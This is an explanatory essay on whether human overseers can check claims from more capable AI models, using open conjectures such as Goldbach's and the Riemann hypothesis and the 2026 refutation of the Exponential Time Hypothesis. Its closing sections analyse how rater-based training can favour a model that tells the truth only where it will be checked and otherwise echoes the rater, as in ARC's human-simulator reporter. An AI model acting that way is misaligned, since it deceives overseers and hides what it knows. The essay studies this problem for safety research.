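# Can human overseers judge what a more capable AI model knows? Open mathematical conjectures and the limits of oversight

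## When is a claim beyond an overseer's ability to check?

Companies train AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad stages. A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. People then shape its behaviour by judging its answers. Usually, raters compare two replies to the same question and choose the better one, a second model learns to score replies by predicting those choices, and training adjusts the first model so that its replies score higher. An *overseer* is a person or group that judges a model's outputs, either to train it or to decide whether to rely on it.

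Training a model on human ratings works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If the model names the wrong capital of Australia, a rater can look it up, and the low mark pushes the model towards right answers. But if the model confidently answers a question that the rater can neither look up nor work out, the rater can only mark the answer on how convincing it looks. That mark may have little to do with the truth, but training uses it in the same way.

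Claims become harder to check as the *capability gap* grows, meaning the difference between what a model can work out and what its overseer can work out unaided. Mathematics already has an example. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude, Anthropic's model. The hypothesis, a statement about the prime numbers, had stood unproved for 167 years. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He conceded in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

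*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to keep human judgement reliable when the model is more capable than the human, though some papers, including *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), use the term for the problem itself. That paper also proposed a way to study the problem before models became more capable than people. Researchers pick tasks at which human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and the AI system both fail, then test whether the non-specialists do better with the system's help. They score the results against the specialists' answers.

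An *open conjecture* is a precise mathematical statement that nobody has proved or disproved, so an overseer has no answer key to check against. Its truth isn't a matter of interpretation or taste, which makes it an unusually clean test of oversight, yet perhaps no specialist knows the answer.

### What Alice says and what Alice thinks

In 2020, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), drew a distinction between *accessible* and *inaccessible* information that helps describe what an overseer cannot check. Suppose a model predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. What Alice says is accessible, because anyone can check the predictions by waiting and listening. To predict well, the model may also build up a detailed internal picture of what Alice is thinking. What she thinks is inaccessible, even if the model's picture of it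 is excellent, because nobody has anything to check that picture against.

Under Christiano's definition, information is accessible if the overseer can check it directly, using other accessible information, or if it comes by transfer, meaning that the simplest model that gives right answers on checkable matters also gives right answers about it. For example, a model trained to predict the next minute, hour and day might also predict the next month. Information is inaccessible if no combination of checking and transfer can reach it. Christiano treated accessibility as a matter of degree, since some things are merely harder to check than others, but for simplicity he asked only whether a check was possible even once during training.

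The transfer route is shakier, as Christiano acknowledged. It makes a fact accessible only if the transferred answers are right, or are at least evidence about the truth. But an overseer who cannot check those answers also cannot easily tell a good transfer from a bad one. So a fact can be accessible in this sense even when the overseer has no strong reason to trust the model that reports it.

One of Christiano's other pairs comes very close to mathematics. Whether an argument is convincing is accessible, because it is enough to show the argument to people and ask them. Whether it is correct may not be. (He thought the distinction mattered for safety because AI systems might be able to act on information that people could not get out of them.)

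### Four grades of checkability

Between "easy to check" and "inaccessible" there is a good deal of room, and mathematics has examples all the way along. It helps to sort claims by what the overseer can do with them:

1. The overseer can find the answer. The sum of 4,817 and 2,956 is 7,773, and a rater who doubts it can add the numbers again.
2. The overseer can check the answer once someone else has found it. The factors of a large number are the standard example.
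3. The overseer can check the answer only with help, as with a proof that runs to hundreds of pages in an unfamiliar field.
4. The overseer cannot check the answer by any known means. Until November 2026 the bare assertion that the Riemann hypothesis is true was a claim of this kind.

Finding the factors of a large number can be much harder than checking them. For example, 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Someone looking for these factors by dividing by one prime after another would try more than ten million primes before finding one that works. Checking the factors takes one long multiplication, which is tedious by hand but takes no talent. The pair of factors is a *certificate*, an object that lets someone check a claim even if they couldn't have found the answer themselves.

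Finding a solution is usually harder than checking one because it means searching through many candidates instead of testing one. A problem counts here as "easy to solve" if a computer can solve it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and as "easy to check" if a computer can test a proposed solution within the same kind of limit. Every problem that is easy to solve is also easy to check, and the P versus NP question is whether the reverse is true. Most computer scientists expect that it isn't. If they are right, there will always be problems on which a weak checker can check a much stronger solver's answers.

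A certificate also puts overseers in about the best position they can hope for, because they don't have to trust the model's honesty. Once they have the factors, it doesn't matter whether the model is reliable or found them by luck. Hindustan Times makes the same point about proofs that software can check. A model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, but only those that pass the check count.

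Long proofs are harder to check. A proof is in principle a certificate too, because a patient reader can go through it in order and check that each step follows from the ones before. But the reader needs years of training to do this, and authors leave out whatever they think their colleagues can fill in. Yates (2026) observes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that checking the proof of a significant result usually takes months.

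Even a model's developer can misjudge whether its proofs are correct. In February 2026 OpenAI published its model's attempts at First Proof, a set of research problems that leading experts in their fields had written and already solved. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company at first believed the attempt at the second problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by outside mathematicians. It still gave at least five other attempts a high chance of being correct. OpenAI could not settle the matter alone, but it could get much further with help from people who knew the subject.

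An overseer can also get help from a second model that argues against the first in front of a human judge, as in debate, or from software, if someone has written the proof in a language such as Lean, in which a computer can test every step. The overseer then has to trust the source of the help, whether it is an expert, the opposing model or the software. Help is also of use only if the material to be checked is available. On the day he released the Riemann proof, Alpöge also released a long paper, written with the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. When Hindustan Times wrote about the paper, the paper's online repository listed a numerical certificate on which the proof depends as not yet released, so even expert readers could not check that part.

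### How a claim changes grade

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a formula that Bernhard Riemann linked to the distribution of the primes in 1859. It states that, apart from a well-understood set at the negative even integers, all the points where the function equals zero lie on a single straight line. Computers had found trillions of those points, all on the line, according to a social media post in NDTV Profit's *What Is Reimann Hypothesis That Anthropic Mathematician Claims To Have Solved?*. There are infinitely many such points, so checking them one by one cannot prove the hypothesis.

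Suppose that in October 2026 a model had told a rater only that the Riemann hypothesis is true. The reply would have been correct, but the rater had no way to establish that. Mathematicians had widely assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes. The rater might well have given the reply a good mark for agreeing with the experts' expectation, and would have given the same mark if that expectation had been wrong.

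On 20 November Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the result. The claim moved from the fourth grade to the third, because an overseer who knows no number theory can now confirm it with help, by running the checkers or relying on people who did.

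The wording of the claim was the same before and after, so a grade applies to a claim together with a particular overseer, that overseer's tools, and the evidence that comes with the claim. "By no known means" describes the state of knowledge on a given date. It does not mean "never", because a certificate can suddenly make the claim checkable.

### Goldbach's conjecture

The running example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Thus 10 is 3 + 7, and 28 is 5 + 23. It is the modern form of a proposal Christian Goldbach made in a letter to the mathematician Leonhard Euler on 7 June 1742. Nobody has proved it or found an exception. In 2013 Harald Helfgott proved a weaker result, that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Goldbach's conjecture implies this result but does not follow from it.

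Whether a single even number is the sum of two primes can be checked in a finite number of steps. For 98, subtracting 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 or 17 never leaves a prime, but subtracting 19 leaves 79, which is prime. The pair (19, 79) is a short certificate for 98, and it would immediately refute a model's claim that 98 was a counterexample.

A true counterexample would be an even number where subtracting a prime up to half its size never leaves a prime. An overseer could confirm one by checking all those primes, if the number were small enough. Computers have confirmed the conjecture for every even number below 4 × 10¹⁸, so any counterexample is larger than that. Checking a number around 10¹⁹ would mean going through roughly 10¹⁷ primes, which a large computing cluster could plausibly do. With a hundred-digit number, there would be more than 10⁹⁶ primes to check, too many for any computer to finish,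 so the overseer would need a separate proof that the number is an exception.

No amount of this checking can prove such a conjecture true, however, because each confirmed case rules out one possible exception and leaves infinitely many. George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that at least half of the whole numbers from 1 up to any larger number have an odd number of prime factors (counting repeats, and taking 1 to have zero, an even number). *A mesterséges intelligencia segíthet az egymillió dolláros probléma megoldásában* (2024), an article on the Hungarian news site Index, reports that the conjecture was found in 1960 to fail at 906,180,359. Hundreds of millions of smaller cases agree with it. Goldbach's conjecture has held more than four billion times as far, which is a reason to believe it, but the evidence is of the same kind.

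If a model says Goldbach's conjecture is false, it might be able to supply a counterexample, an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, which a machine could test by brute force. Showing that the conjecture is true would require a proof, and nobody has one or knows how long one would be. If a model says the conjecture is true without supplying a proof, its overseer has no way to check the claim.

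### Three situations that look alike

The problem people often describe as a model knowing more than its overseer covers three situations that call for different responses.

A claim can be beyond an overseer's ability to check because nobody, including the model, knows the answer. The model's training data holds the same published evidence that mathematicians have, so if it simply answers "true", it is guessing or repeating common opinion. A rater who knows no number theory can still look up whether the problem is open and mark down a reply that claims certainty without support. The weakness of this check is that a model with a new argument of its own would also contradict the published record.

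In another case, the model knows the answer and can show it. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The conjecture concerns how fast the number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart can grow as more points are placed in a plane. Because it is about growth, no single drawing could refute it, and the refutation needed both a construction and a proof. Human mathematicians could work on that proof, and within weeks they had substantially improved the result. The model may have been more capable than its overseers, but they had a proof they could check, and it is sensible to ask for one whenever a model is in this position.

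The hard case is when a model knows something but cannot show overseers that it is true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record if people take a given series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks fine whatever is really happening. The model may "know" about the tampering, in the sense that it represents the fact and uses it to predict the picture, but the picture doesn't reveal it. Information that a model represents and uses internally but does not necessarily report is its *latent knowledge*.

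The mathematical counterpart would be a model whose internal workings reliably tracked whether conjectures were true, but which had no proof of Goldbach's conjecture. Asked about the conjecture, it would give the same answer as a model that was guessing. Someone could in principle check the cameras by walking into the room and looking, but if Goldbach's conjecture is true, the closest equivalent is finding a proof.

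## Can a model know that an open conjecture is true?

Most mathematicians would say that nobody yet knows whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, however good the evidence, because they usually count a statement as known only once someone has proved it. By that standard, a model could never know that an open conjecture is true, because if it had a proof, the conjecture would no longer be open. A model that could reliably tell true conjectures from false ones without proofs would have something less than knowledge, but its overseer would still want to know how much weight to give its judgments.

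The philosopher A. C. Paseau argued in *Knowledge of Mathematics without Proof* (2015) that, contrary to the usual standard, people can know a mathematical statement without a proof if they have enough evidence of other kinds. He also argued that some of what mathematicians count as knowledge from proof already rests on such evidence. For example, a mathematician who cites a theorem without reading its proof relies on the author and the referees.

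Tests for large prime numbers are a good example for Paseau's side. Each round of the Miller–Rabin test does a calculation with a randomly chosen number. A candidate that isn't prime passes a round with probability at most one in four, so it passes 50 rounds with probability below 1 in 10³⁰. Passing all 50 doesn't prove that a candidate is prime, but a mistake in a long written proof is far more likely than a false pass. Don Fallis argued in 1997 that, as far as knowledge goes, mathematicians have no good reason to reject evidence like this.

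Computer scientists have had a similar debate about their own open problems. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, warned against too much scepticism because discarding all evidence short of proof would not help anyone reach the truth faster. He agreed with Scott Aaronson that P ≠ NP would by now count as a law of nature in another science.

The primality test works because the tester chooses numbers at random. But computers have tested Goldbach's conjecture on even numbers in order, starting with the smallest. Alan Baker argued in *Is There a Problem of Induction for Mathematics?* (2007) that this makes the checked cases a biased sample, because all of them are small. However far the computers get, almost every even number will be larger than any they have tried, and a number's size often matters in number theory. Baker concluded that confirmed cases alone should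 not carry much weight.

### The odds on Goldbach

A probabilistic estimate gives a better reason to believe the conjecture than the confirmed cases do. Near a large number n, about one whole number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. There are about n/2 ways to split n into two whole numbers. If each number were independently prime with probability 1/ln n, both parts would be prime with probability 1/ln² n, so an even n should be the sum of two primes in about n/(2 ln² n) ways.

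| Even number n | Estimated ways | Actual ways |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,620 | 5,402 |
| 4 × 10¹⁸ | about 10¹⁵ | not counted |

The estimates are too low by a factor of about two, but they grow at about the right rate. At 4 × 10¹⁸, where the published check stops, the conjecture requires only one pair of primes, and the estimate is a million billion pairs.

If the pairs were independent, the probability of finding none would be about e to the power of minus 10¹⁵, which has more than 400 trillion zeros after the decimal point. Because the probability shrinks so quickly as n grows, adding the corresponding probabilities for every larger even number multiplies the total by only about 2,000, which removes three of those zeros.

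This calculation partly addresses Baker's worry. The sample is biased towards small numbers, but that bias makes the test harder for Goldbach's conjecture to pass. At n = 100, the crude estimate gives about a 9 per cent chance that no pair of primes sums to n, so if the conjecture were going to fail by chance, it would most likely have failed among the small numbers that computers have checked.

But primes aren't random, and the calculation isn't a proof. The same formula gives about 10¹⁵ ways to write the odd number 4 × 10¹⁸ + 1 as a sum of two primes, when there can be at most one. Two odd numbers add up to an even number, so one of the primes would have to be 2. The formula fails here because it treats the two parts as independent, although if one is odd the other must be even.

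For even numbers the same dependence doubles the estimate, because the two parts are either both odd or both even. In the 1920s, G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood worked out similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5, 7 and the other odd primes. Together with the doubling, these multiply the crude figure by at least 1.32 for every even n, and for a million they raise it to about 4,600. Most of the remaining shortfall arises because primes are more common among smaller numbers. Nobody has proved that there is no further dependence among larger even numbers. Mathematicians proved in the late 1930s that exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture, if there are any, make up a share of the even numbers that approaches zero, but there could still be infinitely many.

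In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's leading model, helped rule out one way Goldbach's conjecture could have been false. *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that a user calling himself Captain Sude announced that the model had proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two whole numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. Goldbach's conjecture implies this, since a prime has exactly one prime factor. In 2024 Alexander Mangerel had proved it for all sufficiently large even numbers, but only by assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. The new proof, which began as a two-page document and passed a check in Lean, covers every even number above 2 without that assumption. It should raise confidence in Goldbach's conjecture only slightly, however, because numbers with an odd number of prime factors are much more common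 than large primes. About half of all whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, whereas near 4 × 10¹⁸ only about one in 43 is prime.

### Two conjectures that passed every test for years

The Pólya conjecture, which holds for hundreds of millions of cases before it fails, is the usual warning against trusting numerical evidence. C. B. Haselgrove proved it false in 1958 without finding a counterexample, though he expected one around 10³⁶¹. In 1980 Minoru Tanaka found the smallest counterexample, which is only 906,150,257.

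Pólya's conjecture can be described as a walk through the whole numbers in order, with a step up for each number that has an even number of prime factors and a step down for each that has an odd number. The conjecture says that, after the start, the walk never gets above zero. If coin flips decided the steps, the walk would cross zero infinitely often, so the random model counted against the conjecture from the beginning, and the conjecture is in fact false. It survived so long because the downward steps tend to outnumber the upward ones, by an average of roughly 0.7 times the square root of the number of steps taken. A random walk typically wanders by a similar amount, so it takes an unusually large upward swing to overcome that lead.

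The Mertens conjecture concerns a similar walk that skips every number divisible by a square larger than 1. According to the conjecture, for any n above 1, the walk is less than √n away from zero after n numbers. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985, using precise values of the points where Riemann's zeta function equals zero. Nobody has found a specific n at which it fails, though computers have checked every n up to 10¹⁶. Treating the steps as coin flips would again have suggested that the conjecture is false, because a random walk goes more than √n away from zero infinitely often.

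The failures of the Pólya and Mertens conjectures give only limited reason to doubt Goldbach's. The checked cases supported those two conjectures, but the random model suggested they were false. For Goldbach's conjecture, the checked cases and the random model agree. If an AI model expresses confidence in a conjecture, an overseer can at least ask what kind of evidence it has. A calculation of how many chances the conjecture has to succeed is much stronger evidence than the fact that it holds for the first billion cases.

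### Credence before proof

It isn't obvious what a probability means for a statement that is already either true or false. *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique* gives the example of a network of n points with a single largest group whose members are all linked to each other. The group is hidden and has n^0.49 members. The network already determines whether point 17 belongs to the group, but finding the group may take far too long. With 10,000 points, the group has about 91 members, so someone who had not yet looked at the links might give point 17 a 0.9 per cent probability of belonging to it, and change that figure after some computing.

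Ordinary probability theory requires anyone who is certain of the axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them. *What's the probability of the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2017) suggests treating a probability as the output of an approximation algorithm, the best answer that limited computing can give to a problem too hard to solve outright.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, gives a precise account of good credences for limited reasoners. It describes a market with a share for each mathematical statement. A share in Goldbach's conjecture pays $1 if the conjecture is true, so a price of 97 cents expresses a credence of 97 per cent. Every day a program proves more theorems, and the market sets new prices. The traders are also programs, and each must choose its trades within a reasonable running time.

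The market is a *logical inductor* if no trader of this kind can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the market charges 30 cents for every claim that some far-off digit of π is a 7, and one claim in ten turns out to be true. A trader who sells a share in each claim makes 20 cents on average, and can go on doing so for ever. To stop this, the market has to bring its price down to about 10 cents before anyone has calculated the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm that meets the criterion and proved that its prices settle down in the long run. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, the price of its share eventually falls to zero, and if the axioms prove it, the price eventually rises to $1. (If they do neither, it settles somewhere strictly in between.)

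An overseer can't tell from the criterion when "eventually" will be. The criterion applies only in the limit, so a logical inductor would still satisfy it if someone replaced its probabilities for the first billion days with nonsense. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and nobody has shown that a trained language model behaves like a logical inductor. The theory therefore gives an overseer no guarantee about a figure such as "97 per cent" from a model today.

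Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu started from calculations like the one for Goldbach. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), they looked for a general procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it, and returns a best estimate. Without an argument to the contrary, the procedure would treat two quantities as independent and estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages. In the Goldbach case, the argument that two numbers with an even sum are both odd or both even would double the estimate. They called such arguments heuristic. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be overturned by one more observation.

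They had methods for some special cases but no procedure that did everything they wanted, and they presented the general problem as open. If somebody solved it, a model could support its credence with a list of arguments, and an overseer could rerun the estimate. That would be a real improvement on a bare percentage, but it would not reveal what the list had left out. A model that left out the distinction between odd and even numbers could still estimate that a million billion pairs of primes add up to 4 × 10¹⁸ + 1, when in fact none do.

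### Judging a model by its record

Some people who sort day-old chicks by sex are highly accurate without being able to say how they do it. According to *reliabilism*, a view that Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, they can still know which chicks are female. On a simple version of the view, a true belief is knowledge if the process that produced it is reliable, whether or not the believer can explain it. A model could then know that Goldbach's conjecture is true without being able to offer a proof or any other evidence.

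The farmer who buys the chicks also needs a reason to trust the sorter, and can get one by checking the sorting once the chicks have grown up. An overseer could likewise ask a model about several hundred conjectures, keep its answers, and grade them when proofs or refutations appear.

The record of correct answers would have to be long. A model with an error rate of almost 14 per cent would still have a one in twenty chance of answering twenty questions out of twenty correctly. Ruling out an error rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes 299 correct answers in a row. Mathematicians used to settle famous conjectures far too slowly to provide such a record, but AI systems now settle questions much faster. OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026 alone, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

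Even a model with a long record of correct answers about other conjectures might be wrong about Goldbach's. Its record would cover only conjectures that somebody had managed to settle, and it might be reliable on those but very unreliable on the rest. It could also score very well by repeating what most experts think, so the informative answers would be those where it had disagreed with them. The questions would have to be open when the model finished training, because otherwise it might already have seen the answers.

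No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how well language models judge whether open conjectures are true. In such a test, researchers would ask the model for a probability rather than a yes or no, so that they could check whether about 80 per cent of the statements it rated 80 per cent likely turned out to be true. First Proof covered a related subject, but it asked models for proofs rather than probabilities.

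A forecast of when someone will settle a conjecture doesn't show whether the forecaster knows if it is true. In a passage Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, says that one week before the proof came out, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035. Forecasters who were nine years off about the date could still have been right that the hypothesis was true.

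### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Perhaps the best recent test of expert opinion is a statement that most of the field believed and that now appears to be false. The statement concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of n switches meets every condition on a list. Each condition mentions three switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 5 is on". Trying all the settings takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better methods existed, but all of them still took time that grew exponentially with n.

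In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which says that for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least about 2 to the power of cn steps in the worst case. c may be tiny, but it can't shrink as n grows. Researchers then used ETH to argue that hundreds of other problems have no fast solution. Anthropic says more than 800 papers rely on ETH, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

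On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a disproof by one of its internal models. According to Enter.co, the model had found it on 16 October, and OpenAI said it had checked the proof in Lean the next day. A few hours after the announcement, Anthropic said its own model had reached a nearly identical proof, also on 16 October.

The disproof is an algorithm with a proof of how long it takes. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the number of steps is roughly 2 to the power of n log log n/√(log n), up to a constant in the exponent. The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any positive c. Leaving out the constant and taking logarithms to base 2, the factor is 0.97 for a million switches, 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ switches and 0.16 for 2⁶⁰⁰⁰.

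*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates, however, that for 3-SAT in general, no algorithm of this design would beat the older methods below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches, a number with more than 1,800 digits. Baker's complaint about small numbers applies here. Decades of experience with hard 3-SAT problems came entirely from sizes at which the new algorithm is no help, so that experience would have been the same whether ETH was true or false.

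Theorists also believed ETH because very clever people had looked for such an algorithm and not found one. Experts disagreed about how much evidence failed searches provide. Ryan Williams of MIT once put the probability that P = NP at 20 per cent, partly because the field has a better record of finding algorithms than of proving that none exist. Writing on Computational Complexity (2018), Fortnow put the probability close to zero. He argued that proofs that no algorithm exists are rare because they have to deal with infinitely many candidates, whereas finding an algorithm takes only one success. Williams had also doubted ETH in public, and he told AFP in *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he felt vindicated, while Paturi said he was surprised.

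Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams are helping to organise an independent review of the disproof. Their *Message to the TCS Community on ETH* calls the result a "claimed refutation", and Enter.co reports that they warned against taking their involvement as certification. Fortnow had not checked the proof when he wrote two days after the announcement, but he thought it safe to assume that ETH was "toast". By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler versions of the argument. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

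A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reproduces their statement that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own, although they had used ChatGPT extensively to explore the problem. Mazor and Pass's proof is probably more reassuring than the agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic, because it is short enough for specialists to read themselves, while the two companies' nearly identical proofs could share a mistake.

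Some papers still use cautious wording. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says that the companies' papers "claim to refute" ETH, and *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) makes one of its results conditional on a theorem of OpenAI's. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) treat the refutation as settled in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. A Lean check and several shorter proofs by people who know the field make it reasonable to treat ETH as false, though the organisers of the review have promised no certificate.

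A rater in September 2026 would have had none of this. If a model had said that ETH was false, the rater could have looked the question up and learned that the field had long assumed the opposite, as *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) also notes. The rater would then have marked the right answer wrong. A few months earlier, the same rater would have made the same mistake on Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which most experts also believed. These are two striking cases rather than a random sample, and deferring to experts would have given the right mark on the Riemann hypothesis. But they show that expert agreement can't serve as ground truth.

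The experts were also less wrong than a true-or-false mark suggests. Fortnow notes that results derived from ETH may still be true even though ETH isn't. Brunner and colleagues show that many of them hold almost unchanged under an older and weaker assumption, the *Satisfiability Hypothesis* of 1990. It concerns a version of SAT that allows conditions of any length. For a problem description of length L, it rules out any algorithm that takes about 2^(L^c) steps, where c is a fixed number below 1, such as 0.9 or 0.99. The new algorithms are slower than that, so they don't contradict it. Under the older hypothesis, a bound that was exponential in √n becomes exponential in n to a power as close to one half as you like.

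Brunner and colleagues have also listed even weaker assumptions to use if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is refuted too. If a model now told a rater that the hypothesis is false but offered no algorithm, the rater would be in the same position as with ETH in September. The model might have noticed something researchers have missed, or it might have learned that contradicting experts about SAT has lately tended to be correct.

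## What does training reward when the rater cannot tell who is right?

One wrong mark, such as the one a rater would have given a correct answer about ETH, makes little difference to a model. But training uses many marks, and if the errors mostly favour one kind of answer, the model will tend to give that kind of answer. Researchers call this kind of training *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and they call the score it is designed to raise the *reward*. When raters can't settle a question, the reward depends on what they believe.

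### The price of dissent

Suppose a rater is 95 per cent confident that a conjecture is true and marks accordingly, approving the answer "true" 95 per cent of the time and "false" 5 per cent of the time. If each approval is worth 1, "true" earns 0.95 on average and "false" earns 0.05. A model that says "true" a fraction q of the time earns

0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.9q,

which is highest when q is 1. The truth of the conjecture appears nowhere in the formula. If the conjecture is false and the model has somehow worked that out, a correct dissent still earns only 0.05.

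Asking the model for a probability instead doesn't help. A common scoring rule penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If training uses the rater's verdict as the outcome, and that verdict is "true" 95 per cent of the time, a forecast of 95 per cent has the smallest average penalty, so the overseer just gets the rater's own credence back.

A careful rater might give the highest score to the answer "this conjecture is open, but most experts expect it to be true". A model with a reason to expect the opposite would then lose reward by mentioning that reason.

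Now let some of the questions be settled. Say the overseer asks about 1,000 conjectures, of which 800 are true and 200 false, and the rater is 95 per cent confident in every one. Proofs or refutations arrive for 200 of them, with the same share of false ones as in the rest, and the overseer scores those answers by the truth. A model that knew all 1,000 answers could earn the following:

| What the model does | From 200 settled questions | From 800 unsettled questions | Total |
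|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth every time | 200 | 616 | 816 |
| Says "true" every time | 160 | 760 | 920 |
| Tells the truth on settled questions and says "true" on the rest | 200 | 760 | 960 |

Telling the truth every time earns the least reward. A model earns the most by answering accurately when the truth will become known and agreeing with the rater otherwise. An overseer who looked only at the settled questions could not tell this model from an honest one, because both would have perfect records.

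The highest-reward policy works only if the model can tell in advance which questions somebody will settle. If it can't, it has to weigh the chance of being proved right against the penalty for disagreeing. A model that is certain a conjecture is false gets more reward for saying so only if the question has more than a 47 per cent chance of being settled. If the model is 80 per cent sure, the threshold is 60 per cent.

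It is sometimes easy to tell which questions can be checked. A computer can check whether 98 is the sum of two primes, but nobody can yet check whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. Predicting which open conjectures will be settled next is harder, and the run of AI proofs in 2026 has presumably made it harder still. This uncertainty gives a model more reason to be accurate on all of them.

The overseer could also discard the rater's marks on unsettled questions and train only on the settled ones. A model would then lose no reward for disagreeing with the rater on unsettled questions. But the honest model and the one that agrees with the rater whenever the answer can't be checked would both earn 200, so training would not favor either one.

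### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues' report on eliciting latent knowledge is mostly about this tie. They wrote it at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. Their main example of camera tampering is set in a vault where an AI system guards a diamond. Part of that system is the predictor, the model that forecasts the video.

Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a picture of it. A person watching the video would think the diamond is safe, even if the predictor represents the theft. To extract this latent knowledge, researchers add a second component called the reporter, which takes the predictor's internal state as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases where people are confident they know the answer.

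Two different kinds of reporter could do well in that training. A *direct translator* puts into words what the predictor represents about the diamond. A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the video. In ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the human simulator gets the observations right but fills in the rest "as a human would by looking at the data".

When people are right about the diamond, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer. They differ only when the video would fool a person, and a person who has been fooled can't supply the correct label. If such cases get into the training data, their labels are wrong, so the direct translator loses reward for telling the truth while the human simulator loses nothing. More data of the same kind therefore gives the direct translator, at best, the same reward as the human simulator. Astral Codex Ten's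 *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* says the system might as well "flip a coin".

The same split could arise in a model that tracked the truth of conjectures. If its internal state indicated that Goldbach's conjecture was false, a direct translator would say so, while a human simulator would say that it was probably true, as most number theorists would. Nobody could tell the two apart on textbook theorems. The policy with the highest reward in the table is also a human simulator. It predicts what the rater will believe at the time of marking, and that belief will be correct if somebody is about to settle the question.

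### Would a model learn to simulate its rater?

ARC's argument shows only that training could produce a human simulator, not that it will, because ARC studies the worst case. One researcher, the "builder", proposes a training strategy, and another, the "breaker", looks for a plausible story in which it fails. A successful counterexample shows that the strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but it is little evidence of how often that failure would happen in practice.

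There is also a decent argument that honesty is easier to learn. A model that already represents the answer only has to report it, whereas a human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the evidence. If training favours simple solutions, it might therefore favour direct translation. ARC replies that direct translation may not be simple, because the model's concepts may not match ours. It describes learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. Some entrants in ARC's contest for solutions proposed penalising reporters that would work equally well with many different predictors, because a human simulator would. ARC's *ELK prize results* answers that training could produce a scrambled version of the human simulator, which would escape the penalty and still be simpler than direct translation.

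Mathematics strengthens both sides of this argument. "True" and "false" mean much the same to a model as to a mathematician, so an honest answer needs less translation than it might with an unfamiliar theory of physics. But simulating the rater is also very easy when the conjecture is famous, because the model only has to recall the textbook view. Guessing the rater's view would be harder for an obscure conjecture on which nobody has published an opinion, and training would probably be more likely to produce honest answers there.

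Another objection, which seems weak for present-day models, is that training doesn't automatically find the policy that earns the most reward. RLHF strengthens answers that the model produces, so if a model always reported its own view, RLHF would never reinforce agreement, even if agreement earned more reward. But present-day models learn from human writing before any rater sees them, so they are likely to repeat expert opinion early in RLHF.

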